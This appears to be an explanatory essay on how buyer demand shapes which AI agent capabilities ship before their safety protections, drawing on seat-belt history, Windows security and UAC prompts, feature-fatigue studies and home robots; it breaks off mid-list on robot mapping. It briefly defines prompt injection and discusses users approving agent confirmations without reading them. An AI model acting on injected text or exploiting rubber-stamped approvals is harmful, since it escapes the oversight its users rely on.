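# How consumer product iteration shapes which agentic capabilities get built first

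## What it means for buyers to choose which AI capabilities get built

Product iteration is the cycle in which a company releases a product, measures what people do with it, and changes the next version accordingly. Most consumer technology develops this way, including AI products such as robot vacuum cleaners, voice assistants, companion chatbots, and software that operates a web browser for its user. Many of the newer products are AI agents, which take several actions on their own to pursue a goal, whereas a plain chatbot gives one reply. The abilities that let a system work this way are called agentic capabilities. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents, 24 of which were released or gained major agentic features in 2024 and 2025.

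If product iteration lets buyers determine which agentic capabilities companies build first, the resulting order may not be safe. Each new capability brings some main new risk, and its matching protection is the safeguard against that risk. For an agent that can buy things, the protection might be a spending limit or a confirmation step, where the agent must stop and ask before it acts. An owner can tell within a week whether an agent saves time, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent would fall for prompt injection, which is text in a web page or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. If sales follow what buyers can see, capabilities could reach the market before their protections without anyone intending it.

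Suppose a company releases an app that fills a grocery basket but leaves the user to place the order. The company sees in its usage logs that many baskets go unordered because people forget to come back, and reviewers ask why the app can't place the order itself. When the product team divides its budget, it can estimate how many orders automatic ordering would recover. It has no similar figure for a spending limit, because the app can't yet place orders and so nobody has lost money that way. The next version therefore orders automatically, and if it sells, rivals copy it.

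*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes the end of this sequence in general terms. A supplier keeps improving a product that sells, and competitors imitate it, as TikTok's competitors did with short clips. The paper's longer example is the web browser. Chrome gained users with tabs, video and extensions while Internet Explorer lost users, and Microsoft's replacement browser now runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The paper also lists pop-up blockers among the features that drew people to Chrome, so the cycle can spread protections too, at least when users feel the nuisance themselves.

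### Persistence, self-modelling and autonomy

Persistence means that an AI system's memory, goals or activity continue between sessions. A kitchen assistant is persistent if it is told about a child's nut allergy in January and still leaves nuts out of the recipes in March. An always-on agent is more persistent because it keeps running while the user is away and can start work without a new request.

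Self-modelling means keeping and using a description of oneself. A robot vacuum does this when it tracks its position in the flat to find its way back to the charger. But the term covers very different abilities, and some are easier for buyers to notice than others.

Owners can see the effects of a robot's model of its body and position when it finishes the bedroom without getting stuck under the sofa. A character written into a settings file (a name, a manner, perhaps a life story that the software feeds to the language model before each conversation) is even easier to notice, because it is apparent from the first sentence and the owner can sometimes edit it.

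The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, use the term situational awareness for a system's grasp of what it is, how its developers trained it and how it affects the world. A chess program has none. Buyers can hardly observe it, because a chatbot that describes itself as a language model may be repeating its settings file rather than drawing on what it learned in training. But Boudry and Friederich expect developers to have strong incentives to build situational awareness, because systems that have it will be more powerful. If they are right, buyers could favour it without seeing it, by preferring the product that works better.

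Autonomy means acting without a person approving or directing each step, as when an agent reorders washing powder without asking. The term does not imply an independent will, and Staufer and colleagues restrict it in the same way. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a program that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised in the background all day. The paper sorts agents into five levels by the role left to the user, and shows how the same agent would handle a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022 at each level.

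| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user does the planning | Direct everything |
| L2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan, take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for preferences and expertise | Comment, pause, request changes |
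| L4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approve or refuse |
| L5 | Observer | Plans, researches and writes the whole report | Read the activity log, hit the emergency off-switch |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts this scale and adds that higher levels call for stricter controls. Other scales may use the same labels differently. As *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out, the "consultant" is the AI at one level of an older scale, but the user in this one.

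Feng and colleagues point out that if an L4 agent needs only one simple approval to start earning money by itself, its risks are close to those of an L5 agent, and they worry about users who approve without reading. A confirmation step may therefore provide little protection. Their proposed test for assigning levels also depends partly on capability. An evaluator runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds, so a clumsy agent that its developer built to run alone would rank below L5 because it fails alone. For a product on sale, the level at which it runs by default is probably the better guide.

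A company can ship the same model at L2 or L4, so the choice is partly commercial, and buyers' preferences can influence it.

### How far products evolve

Market selection occurs when some product traits spread more than others because people are more likely to buy, keep or copy the products that have them. Economists have long compared this to natural selection, and the comparison can be fairly exact. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants spread faster than others. Boudry and Friederich find all three in consumer markets. Many different products compete, most new products descend from earlier ones, and buyers' choices make some product lines spread while others disappear.

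How much that explains is less clear. Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes how the average of any trait changes between generations and contains no biology at all:

ΔZ = Cov(w, z)/W + E(w·d)/W

Here z is how much of the trait a product has, Z is the average of z over all products in use, w is the factor by which a product's user base grows, W is the average of w, and d is the change in the trait between one version and the next. Cov is covariance and E is an average. The covariance term captures buyers moving towards products with the trait, and the other term captures designers changing the products.

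Suppose two grocery assistants have 100 owners each. One orders by itself (z = 1) and the other asks first (z = 0), so the average across owners is 0.5. If a year later 300 people own the self-ordering assistant and 100 own the other, the average is 0.75, and the whole rise comes from the covariance term. If instead nobody switches but the second assistant gets automatic ordering in an update, the average rises to 1 and the covariance term is zero. Someone tracking only the share of owners with a self-ordering assistant would see a larger rise in the second case, even though no buyer switched.

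Designers' choices often have a large effect on consumer software. Engineers plan ahead, make large changes at once and copy ideas from rivals, whereas biological inheritance runs mostly from parent to child in small steps. Boudry and Friederich therefore prefer to compare AI development with domestication. They do not take "domesticated" to mean "safe", since breeders made many dogs meek and some vicious, depending on what the breeders wanted.

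Researchers disagree about whether competition for buyers makes AI safer. Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety, with performance outweighing the economic incentives to make models safer. His evidence is mainly the move from transparent, rule-based programs to opaque learned ones, which reflects changes in research methods more than anything households chose. Boudry and Friederich reply with aviation, where airlines competed on safety and a serious lapse could help ruin one. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. This is a good counterexample, but regulators and courts also put pressure on airlines, and a plane crash gets much more news coverage than a leaked password.

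In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, who object that even if companies select for docility, markets can select for speed to market over safety. Boudry answers that people are still doing the selecting, as they were when tobacco companies designed cigarettes for maximum appeal. That counters the fear of blind evolution, his main target, but it also concedes that a market under full human control can produce consumer products that are bad for customers. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that even controlled breeding can go wrong because selectors judge only outward behaviour, and no amount of such testing can rule out rare catastrophic failures. They are discussing AI that can itself evolve, but the point seems to apply with more force to someone choosing an app from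 its reviews.

### Demand pull and its rivals

Economists argued about the same question long before AI. Some held that what buyers want determines what companies invent (demand pull), and others that companies build whatever has just become technically possible (technology push).

Jacob Schmookler made the classic case for demand pull in the 1950s and 1960s. He argued that the ability to invent is widespread and follows profit, so bigger markets should attract more inventions. Across up to 23 industries, he found that an industry's investment accounted statistically for 85 to 92 percent of the variation in the number of patents on equipment for that industry. Scherer (1982), in *Demand-Pull and Technological Invention*, repeated the test with 443 large American corporations and 245 manufacturing industries. The relationship held but was weaker, at about 54 percent for equipment and only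 15 to 20 percent for industrial materials. Scherer's results are evidence that demand steers invention, but they don't cover households, because the buyers were manufacturers and he left out inventions with only consumer uses.

Studies of individual innovations often favour demand as well. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, review eight works on the question, including Myers and Marquis's study, which found that market factors were primary in 45 percent of successful innovations and technical opportunity in 21 percent. Chidamber and Kon criticise the methods because researchers mostly looked back at products that had already succeeded. Companies that ignore their users seldom succeed, so finding that successful ones attended to users proves little. Casey, by contrast, traced high-fructose corn syrup, a large commercial success, to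 medical research on cell metabolism.

According to Chidamber and Kon, Mowery and Rosenberg's *The influence of market demand upon innovation* argues that demand-pull studies confuse human wants, which are endless, with market demand. To show demand pull, a researcher would need to show that the demand curve had shifted, meaning that people were buying more at the same price. People have wanted a machine to do the housework for generations, so that want alone can't explain why a company launches one in a particular year. Later work has mostly stopped trying to choose between technology and demand as the source of innovation. *Technology push and demand pull perspectives in innovation studies* finds that both are sources, and that companies' competences match one to the other.

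Business customers and competitive pressure may also shape which AI agent capabilities get built. Of the 30 agents in the index by Staufer and colleagues, 13 are tools for automating work inside companies, and a capability developed for an office can reach the home later as a by-product. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) expects agents that act autonomously and adapt to have a competitive advantage over systems with humans in the loop. Its examples, such as financial trading and military strategy, are far from household use.

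Investors are the other group that could determine which capabilities get built first. They can fund a product based on a demonstration, before any household owns one. Demonstrations favour capabilities that look impressive for five minutes, and they may not show autonomy, since a person can control a filmed robot remotely (teleoperation). If investors set the order, funding should depend on how impressive the demonstrations look, regardless of how owners later use the products.

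### Four questions for each product

Four questions make the claim about buyers checkable, product by product:

1. When did the capability ship? The date that counts is when ordinary customers could use it, and at what autonomy level, which may be long after the announcement.
2. How did buyers respond? Sales are one measure. Continued use is usually a better one, along with returns, complaints and whether owners switched the feature off.
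3. When did the matching protection arrive? This is often hard to date. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, which leaves open whether the safeguards were missing or merely undocumented.
4. What forced it? Candidates include customers, a court, a regulator, a public failure and the company's own judgement.

Suppose the answers show that a capability shipped, sales rose, companies built more of it, and the protection came two years later. The dates alone wouldn't show that demand caused this order.

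A product can spread for reasons unrelated to the trait in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* notes that variants may reproduce at different rates for reasons other than their differences, such as chance. An autonomous assistant may outsell a cautious one because it's cheaper or comes preinstalled on the phone. A better underlying model can also make an agent both more autonomous and more pleasant to use, so that autonomy and sales rise together even though buyers cared only about the pleasantness.

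Companies may also build for demand they expect, and their products may change what buyers want. Schmookler found that patent applications most closely matched investment from two years earlier. In Scherer's data, inventions most closely matched investment in the same year, and he suggests that corporate inventors may anticipate demand before it has fully developed. A capability that ships before anyone asks for it could therefore still be a response to expected buyers. *AGI imagined* describes people changing their preferences after using AI while the systems change with usage data. In that case, the demand a company measures may partly result from its own products.

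Another reason late protection is weak evidence is that some delay is normal no matter who is in charge, because engineers learn how people misuse a feature by watching them do it. The informative cases are those where the company knew the risk and had a safeguard available but shipped without it.

Better evidence comes from comparisons. Two companies with access to similar technology might sell products with different levels of autonomy and see customers switch from one to the other. A company might withdraw an autonomous feature because owners disliked it, or add a safeguard and gain sales. Laboratory tests of selection can go further by holding the technology fixed and varying only how choices are made.

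## Cars and personal computers, 1956 to 2007

American car makers in the mid-1950s competed on looks and power. The most powerful standard Ford engine went from 130 horsepower in 1954 to 200 in 1956, and rivals' engines grew too. Seat belts, which aircraft makers had fitted for decades, could protect people in these faster cars, but few drivers seemed to want them. Nash Motors put belts in 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history for the US Department of Transportation, gives some of the reasons. Belts were awkward to install and stained clothes, and many people believed they would be safer if a crash threw them clear of the car. Researchers at Cornell University had found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of significant injury.

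### Ford's 1956 safety package

Ford took the Cornell work seriously. Its engineers compared 81 crashed cars that had seat belts with 81 similar cars that had none and were in similar accidents, and found that belts cut injuries by about 60 percent. In September 1955 the company launched its 1956 models with a safety package called Lifeguard. Stronger door latches, a steering wheel that collapsed slowly on impact and a plastic-backed mirror were standard. Dashboard padding cost $16, or $25 with belts. Ford kept the belts optional because putting five in every car would have cost it more than $37 million in a year, and it wasn't sure people would use them. But it spent a third of a $21.8 million advertising budget on promoting safety. In one televised test, a crane lifted a car off the ground by its seat belt.

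The campaign lasted a few months. Chevrolet pulled ahead around the end of 1955, and in late January Ford's management told its publicists to go back to promoting styling and performance. Many people in the industry concluded that "safety doesn't sell". The Henry Ford museum's catalogue entry for one of the advertisements, *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"*, records that the campaign did not increase car sales.

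The sales figures don't support that lesson very well. Every large manufacturer had a bad 1956. Factory sales fell by 26.6 percent across the industry and by 25.5 percent at Ford, whose share of new registrations rose from 27.6 to 28.4 percent. Ford's share had been 30.9 percent in 1954, but Ronan thinks a collapse at Chrysler inflated that year's figure. Ford was also selling a barely changed body against a restyled Chevrolet, so the campaign may have helped even if Ford only held its share. *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*, from Mac's Motor City Garage, agrees that Ford neither gained nor lost against Chevrolet, but takes this to mean that most buyers ignored the campaign.

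The options list is better evidence, because buyers had to decide on the padding and belts separately from the car. According to Ford, 45 percent of its 1956 cars had padding, and one buyer in seven ordered belts. (Ronan also gives 11.2 percent for belts.) In its first year, power steering was ordered by 4 percent of buyers, and automatic transmission by 25 percent. This comparison overstates demand for safety features, since power steering cost far more than $16. But belt sales may understate demand for belts. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford Division, told Congress that suppliers used to making 50 buckles a month faced orders for 1,000 a day, and that dealers ran short.

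Some Ford officials went further and credited the campaign with about 200,000 extra sales, but that number is questionable. McNamara's questionnaire found that 14 percent of 1956 buyers named safety as their main reason for choosing a Ford, and 14 percent of the division's 1,468,730 customers is about 206,000. If the officials got their number this way, they assumed that Ford would have lost all of those buyers without the campaign.

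Ronan concludes that safety does sell. A more cautious reading is that between one in nine and one in seven buyers would pay for belts within months of hearing the case for them, a decent start for a new option, and that there is no good evidence that the rest were put off.

Curbside Classic, a website on old cars, lists several theories about why Ford stopped, including disappointing sales and pressure from General Motors. GM had opposed belts from the beginning. Its safety engineer chaired an industry committee whose report called them "not essential for safe driving", but the report never came out because Ford and Chrysler refused to accept it. GM's executives apparently feared that any talk of crashes would make cars seem less fun. Ralph Nader, the lawyer who became the industry's best-known critic, wrote that they telephoned Ford to complain about the campaign.

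If Nader was right, Ford retreated because GM pressured it, and buyers had little to do with the decision. Competition had begun to spread seat belts. GM had said it would not offer them, but Ford's advertising forced its competitors to respond, and by late autumn 1955 GM was offering belts.

### Law, crash ratings and airbags

In 1959 Volvo began fitting a three-point belt designed by its engineer Nils Bohlin, and it let other manufacturers use the patent for free. American progress came mostly through federal regulation. Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965, and a year later Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for all new cars. New cars had to have belts from 1968. McNamara had warned his colleagues a decade earlier that the government would step in if the industry didn't act, and Ronan suspects that Ford's retreat helped prove him right.

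Ronan attributes 200,000 deaths to the ten-year delay, using Ford's estimate that belts in every car would save 20,000 people a year. That number is almost certainly too high, because people have to wear belts for them to work. In the early 1980s, with belts in nearly every car, only about one American driver in seven wore one. Regulators had tried to make people wear them in 1974 by requiring new cars not to start until the people in front buckled up. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement within the year. Belt use rose only after states began requiring drivers to buckle up, starting with New York in 1984.

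Public crash ratings made it easier for buyers to compare cars on crash safety, which a test drive doesn't reveal. In the late 1970s, the government's road safety agency began running new cars into a barrier at 35 miles an hour and publishing the results.

Airbags had a slower start. GM offered them as an option in the mid-1970s, sold about 10,000 cars with them and then stopped offering them. Fifteen years later Chrysler was making them standard and advertising them. Buyers had changed by then, but federal regulations were also phasing in automatic crash protection, which manufacturers could provide with either airbags or self-fastening seat belts. In 1991 Congress required airbags. Demand alone therefore can't explain the later boom.

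### Protections that buyers cannot check

Consumers Union, the American product-testing organisation, bought 39 brands of seat belt in early 1956 and tested them to destruction. Two-thirds failed, including belts that Chevrolet, Pontiac, Studebaker and Packard sold as options. Buckles broke, stitching tore and floor brackets ruptured. Buyers couldn't have discovered these weaknesses in a shop, or even in ten years of daily use without a crash. Economists call a quality like belt strength a credence quality, because buyers have to take it on trust even after using the product.

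In 1970, George Akerlof explained how hidden quality can drive good products out of a market. Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) illustrates the argument with a used-car market of 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who expects even odds will offer $2,000. Nobody sells a $3,000 car at that price, so only lemons come up for sale, and once buyers notice, the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold even though plenty of people would have paid $3,000 for one they could trust. A careful seat belt maker in 1956 had a similar problem, because customers couldn't tell its belts from ones that would tear.

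Hidden quality can change what a company builds first. Suppose a company can add either of two features to its product, each costing $20 per unit. The first is visible and worth $40 to a buyer, so it earns the company $20. The second protects against a 1 percent chance of a $6,000 loss over the product's life, an expected loss of $60. How much the second feature earns depends on what buyers know and who suffers the loss.

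| Situation | What the maker can charge or save | Left after the $20 cost | Built first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can verify the protection and would bear the whole loss | $60 | $40 | Protection |
| Buyers cannot verify it, and on average pay half as much | $30 | $10 | Feature |
| Buyers can verify it, but half the loss falls on outsiders | $30 | $10 | Feature |
| The maker must pay the whole loss | $60 | $40 | Protection |

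The protection is profitable in every row, so a company with enough engineers would build both. A company with too few engineers delays the protection only when buyers will pay less than $40 for it, which is two-thirds of its real value. But if buyers can't verify the protection and half the loss also falls on outsiders, they will pay about $15 for protection that costs $20 and would avert $60 of harm, so the company never builds it.

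Experience won't correct this quickly, because 99 of every 100 people who own the unprotected version never suffer the loss and can truthfully write that the product has given them no trouble. The example also assumes that buyers know what protection is worth in principle. Drivers who thought it was safer to be thrown from the car in a crash would have paid nothing for even a perfect belt, and buckle tests would not have changed their minds.

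Even well-informed buyers have little reason to pay for security that protects other people. Anderson cites an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which criminals take over thousands of home computers and use them to flood a website with traffic. A computer's owner might pay $100 for software to protect himself, but would be unlikely to pay even $1 to stop his machine from attacking Amazon. In a later paper, Anderson and Moore compare insecure computers to air pollution because both harm other people.

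Liability can push companies to fix problems that buyers don't see. When an American bank customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud than the European ones, even though they spent less on security. Their liability gave them a reason to spend the money well. The countries differ in other ways too, but it is hard to explain the gap by customers' tastes, since few people choose a bank for the security of its cash machines.

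In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) apply the same reasoning to AI companies, as do more formal models of investment in AI safety. They think customers, courts and regulators give AI companies the usual incentives to make safe products, but weaker ones. They expect buyers of complex machine learning systems to be no better able to inspect them than passengers are to inspect the software in an aircraft. They also treat the assumption that companies care only about profit as a worst case, because people who work at AI companies often care about the harm their products could do.

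### Why insecure software won

Hidden quality was only part of Anderson's explanation for the state of computer security in 2001. His larger point was that software markets reward speed. A word processor becomes more useful as more people use it, because they can exchange files. The first copy of a program is expensive to make, and later copies cost almost nothing. Once people have learned a program and bought other software to go with it, switching is hard. These conditions favour a single dominant product, so a company does better to release a flawed product early than a solid one late. Anderson sums up the attitude as "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and calls it perfectly rational.

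To become dominant, a company also needs other companies to write programs for its system, and strict security makes that harder. Windows 95 and 98 had little or no security. Windows NT, Microsoft's system for offices, had access controls, but most applications ran with an administrator's full powers, which made the controls irrelevant. Strict security would have made Windows less valuable to the developers Microsoft was trying to attract, even if it would have benefited users.

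This is an account of demand, but households are only one source of it. Someone who bought a Windows PC in 1998 because it ran the most programs was not expressing a preference for weak security. Microsoft had attracted those programs partly by making few demands on developers. Anderson's argument also depends on how much of an advantage being first gives. Askell and colleagues cite research finding that latecomers often do better because they can learn from the leader's mistakes. The pressure to ship early should be strongest where customers get locked in, and weaker for a gadget they can replace the next year.

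Akerlof's argument assumes that sellers know more than buyers, but not everyone accepts that software companies do. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) argues that sellers of security are as ill-informed as their customers. It cites a survey in which nearly all companies rated their security controls equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

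Anderson's arithmetic gives the objection some support. He imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who spends 1,000 hours a year looking will find about one. A defender who spends 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000 (Anderson's text has 100,000, apparently a slip), which leaves a 99 percent chance that the defender has missed the attacker's bug. A company can therefore test far more than any attacker and still not know whether its product is safe, but it at least knows how much testing it did, and buyers don't.

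Outside testing is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on who pays the tester. Under the American government's old scheme for rating secure computers, the government itself evaluated the products it meant to rely on. Under the later international scheme, the Common Criteria, the company selling the product hired the evaluator and could shop around for a lenient one. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and found the process unsatisfactory in all of them. The car crash ratings avoided this problem because a public agency did the testing.

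Microsoft changed course in January 2002, when Bill Gates wrote to all employees that fixing security problems should come before adding features when they had to choose. Worms had spread through the company's server software the year before, and these public failures had embarrassed large customers, who could threaten to take their business elsewhere in a way that households could not. Microsoft stopped much of its work on Windows for weeks to train programmers and look for flaws, and in 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall for everyone. By the time Gates wrote, Microsoft had long since won the market for desktop computers, which fits the order Anderson had described, with security arriving once the race for users was over.

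### Vista's permission prompts

Windows Vista went on sale to consumers in January 2007 with a conspicuous protection. About three-quarters of PCs had a single account with full administrative powers, so any program its owner ran could change anything on the machine. Vista gave these owners ordinary powers by default. When a program tried to do something more serious, such as install software or turn off the firewall, the screen switched to a protected mode that malicious programs couldn't imitate, and the owner had to approve the change. Microsoft called this User Account Control, and in the terms used for AI agents it was a confirmation step.

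Computerworld called User Account Control (UAC) one of the most hated features of Windows Vista, and reported that Microsoft had cut back its prompts even before launch. A magazine editor claimed that most users turned it off within moments, but Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008) disputed this. Ben Fathi, then the vice president in charge of core Windows development, gives the company's own data in *User Account Control* (2008) and is unusually frank about what had gone badly.

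In Vista's first months, half of all sessions included at least one prompt. (A session ran from logging on to logging off, or for 24 hours.) After a major update, the figure fell to a third. Users approved 89 percent of prompts before the update and 91 percent after. In a laboratory study, only 13 percent of participants could say specifically why they were seeing a prompt, and some didn't remember having seen one.

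The approval rate is weak evidence that people approved prompts carelessly, because most prompts appeared when the owner had just tried to install or change something, and "yes" was usually the right answer. A more important figure is how often people refused malicious programs, which Fathi doesn't give. The 13 percent is more worrying, because people who don't know what they are approving can't tell the rare bad request from the many good ones. Fathi was concerned that users were answering out of habit, and the same concern has returned with AI agents.

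Microsoft had caused much of the problem, since Windows itself produced about 40 percent of the prompts. Users who ran a program from the internet often got a warning from the browser and then another from Vista. When Microsoft tried a clearer design, 83 percent of participants could explain why the prompt had appeared. A confirmation step can evidently fail because of bad design, whether or not users want one.

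The prompts also put commercial pressure on software companies to reduce a risk that had been hidden from users, which may have mattered more than anything users clicked. A program that set off a prompt every time it ran annoyed customers, so its maker had a reason to rewrite it. The number of different programs and tasks causing prompts fell 78 percent, from 775,312 in Vista's early months to 168,149 by August 2008. Fathi attributes much of the drop to developers who stopped demanding powers their programs didn't need, though some of it may reflect people installing less on older machines.

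Microsoft then compromised in Windows 7. By default, as its *User Account Control (UAC)* explains, the system still showed the prompt when a program tried to change the computer, but not when owners changed Windows settings themselves. The company promised 29 percent fewer prompts overall. The protection survived in a weaker form, much as seat belts stayed in cars after manufacturers dropped the device that stopped cars from starting.

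### Features before and after use

Vista's owners could judge the prompts only after using them for a while. Marketing researchers Debora Viana Thompson, Rebecca Hamilton and Roland Rust had shown in 2005 that people value products differently before and after using them. They ran three studies of digital audio and video players with undergraduates, in groups of 130 to 190 according to CBS News' *Feature Fatigue Hits Gadget Users*.

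In one study, the students compared models with different numbers of features. They expected the model with the most features to be the hardest to use, but 66 percent chose it anyway, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Feature Fatigue Research Proves Simpler Products Are Better* (2006), an announcement from the researchers' university. In another study, the students built their own player from a list of 25 possible features. They chose 20 on average, according to the journalist James Surowiecki, quoted in Coding Horror's *Don't Ask*.

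The remaining study added actual use. Students rated versions of a player with few, some or many features, tried one on a screen, and then judged again. This time 56 percent preferred a simpler model. According to AcaWiki's *Feature Fatigue*, a summary of the paper, people cared more about what the product could do before they used it, and more about how easy it was to use afterwards. Experts and novices both changed their minds.

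TV Technology's *Feature Creep Impedes Digital Appeal* gives the researchers' formula as R = C − D, where R is the extra revenue from added features, C is a bonus for greater capability and D is a penalty for being harder to use. The bonus comes mainly at the first sale, while the penalty comes later, when the customer decides whether to buy from the same company again. A company that chooses its number of features to maximize first sales will therefore add more than is best for its long-term profit. Mercedes-Benz had this problem with electronics that malfunctioned, and eventually removed more than 600 functions from its cars with few complaints.

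Only 56 percent of the students preferred simplicity, so a large minority still wanted the full version. The setting was also artificial, since none of them had to live with a player for a year. Still, the studies explain why product iteration can go wrong when a company relies on sales, which record only what people wanted at the time of purchase.

Later experiments suggest that buyers respond to how varied and how connected a product's features are, as well as to how many it has. Fürst, Pecornik and Hoyer (2023), in *How product complexity affects consumer adoption of new products*, studied smart-home systems and smartphones in four experiments. Variety made people expect a product to be hard to use, while connections between features, such as the blinds lowering when the television is switched on, made it seem more capable. They therefore advise companies to play down variety and emphasise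 connections. The experiments measured expectations and intentions to buy, but not whether people still liked the products after using them.

None of these studies tested a safety feature, but a protection like Vista's scores poorly on the researchers' formula. It gives the product no new function that the owner can see, so C is close to zero, and each interruption adds to D. People tire of features that require their attention, and a product that acts without prompting them requires less of it, so feature fatigue is no reason to expect that experience will turn buyers against autonomy.

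## Home robots from Aibo to the mapping vacuum cleaner, 1999 to 2025

People bought Sony's Aibo, a robot dog released in 1999, to play with, and iRobot's Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner released in 2002, so that they could do something else while it cleaned. Chores became a much bigger business than play. According to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive Summary World Robotics 2025* (2025), companies sold close to 20.1 million consumer robots in 2024, and 97 percent were for domestic tasks such as cleaning floors. Only 536 were for care at home, where surroundings are less orderly and safety requirements are stricter.

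### Robots sold on character

Several companies followed Sony in selling robots mainly on their personality.

| Robot | Maker | First sold | Early price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aibo | Sony | 1999 | ¥250,000 (about $2,500 in the US) | Sony stopped production in 2006 and launched a new model in 2018 |
| Jibo | Jibo, Inc. | 2017 | $899 | The company sold its assets in 2018 |
| Kuri | Mayfield Robotics, owned by Bosch | 2017 (advance orders) | $699 | Bosch closed the business in 2018 |
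| Vector | Anki | 2018 | $250 | The company closed in 2019 |
| Astro | Amazon | 2021 (by invitation) | $999 | Amazon dropped the version for businesses in 2024 |

Sony sold its first 3,000 Aibos in Japan in about 20 minutes, but only about 150,000 in total before it ended production during a round of cost-cutting. It sold 20,000 of the 2018 model in Japan in the first six months, at ¥198,000 plus a subscription. Evidently only a small number of people will pay a lot for a robot that does no practical work.

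Jibo was a tabletop robot with a swivelling head that recognised faces and told jokes. Its makers raised more than $3.6 million from the public in 2014 and then took three years to deliver. By then, Amazon was selling a $50 smart speaker that could do most of the useful things Jibo could. Kuri rolled around the house filming short clips of family life, but Bosch closed the business before most customers had received one. Neither robot had hands, so neither could do much housework. Hands arrived with the home humanoids of 2025 and 2026.

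Anki's failure is harder to explain by a lack of demand. The company said it had sold more than a million robots, mostly toys cheaper than Vector, and its revenue was reportedly close to $100 million in 2017. It closed when a funding round fell through. Amazon never published sales figures for Astro, which patrolled the home with a periscope camera and had cartoonish eyes on its screen.

A robot whose character runs partly on the maker's servers costs its maker money for as long as anyone owns it. Jibo's buyers had paid only once, and in 2019 the robot told its owners that the servers were about to close. The original Aibo ran from a memory stick and needed no server, so hobbyists could keep it going long after Sony had stopped making it. A way to run the robot without its maker, or a guaranteed period of support, would protect owners against a server shutdown, but few buyers ask about either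 while the company looks healthy. Owners' attachment made the loss worse (some held temple funerals for their Aibos), as it later did with software companions.

### Thirteen years without a map

The first Roomba cost $200 and could not track its location. It drove in spirals, followed walls, and changed direction when it hit something, until it had probably covered most of the floor. It still sold very well. *Declaration of Karian Wong in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions* (Wong, 2025), by iRobot's chief financial officer, reports sales of more than 2 million in the first two years. That looks too high, because iRobot announced its millionth sale in October 2004, but even one million is several times what the original Aibo sold in seven years.

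In 2004 iRobot added a charging dock that its robot could find by itself. In 2010 a smaller American company, Neato, began selling a vacuum that mapped rooms with a laser, for about $400. iRobot's first mapping model, the Roomba 980, arrived in 2015 at $899 and made a new map for each job. The Roomba i7 of 2018 kept its maps between jobs, so an owner could name the rooms and send the robot to clean just the kitchen.

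This order doesn't suggest that buyers were demanding maps. Neato sold mapping robots five years before the 980, at less than half its price, yet iRobot still dominated the American market with robots that navigated by bumping into things. Price seems to have changed the market. In 2016 the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a laser-mapping vacuum, made by Roborock, for about $250. Once mapping cost so little, a robot that wandered at random looked like poor value. Technology push and demand pull are hard to separate here, since cheaper sensors made the feature possible and buyers then came to expect it.

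iRobot's own description of its methods is close to a textbook account of product iteration. In iRobot's *Form 10-K* for 2023, its annual report to American investors, the company explains that customer support calls, surveys and performance data from robots in people's homes shape what it develops next. Its goals include more autonomy, and enough intelligence for the robot to finish a job without the owner stepping in. The filing also talks about increasing users' trust, but it means trust that the robot will finish cleaning.

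### How a vacuum cleaner finds its place

A robot needs a map to work out where it is, but it also needs to know where it is to draw the map. Engineers call this problem simultaneous localisation and mapping, or SLAM. The robot solves it by doing a little of both, many times a second:

1. It predicts its new position from its wheels. If it was at (x, y), facing in direction θ, and the wheels have turned enough to move it a distance d, it should now be at (x + d·cos θ, y + d·sin θ). Small errors add up quickly, because wheels slip on rugs. If the robot's heading is wrong by two degrees, it will be 17 centimetres off course after five metres.
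2. It looks for things that don't move. A laser on top measures the distance to walls and furniture in every direction. The Roomba 980 instead used a camera that pointed upwards and picked out distinctive spots, such as the corner of a picture frame.
3. It compares what it sees with what the map predicts for that position, and corrects its estimate, giving more weight to the more reliable source.
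4. It adds newly seen walls and objects to the map, placing them relative to the corrected position.
5. When it comes back to a place it recognises, it measures how far its estimate has drifted and spreads the correction over the route it has just driven. This straightens corridors that had come out bent.

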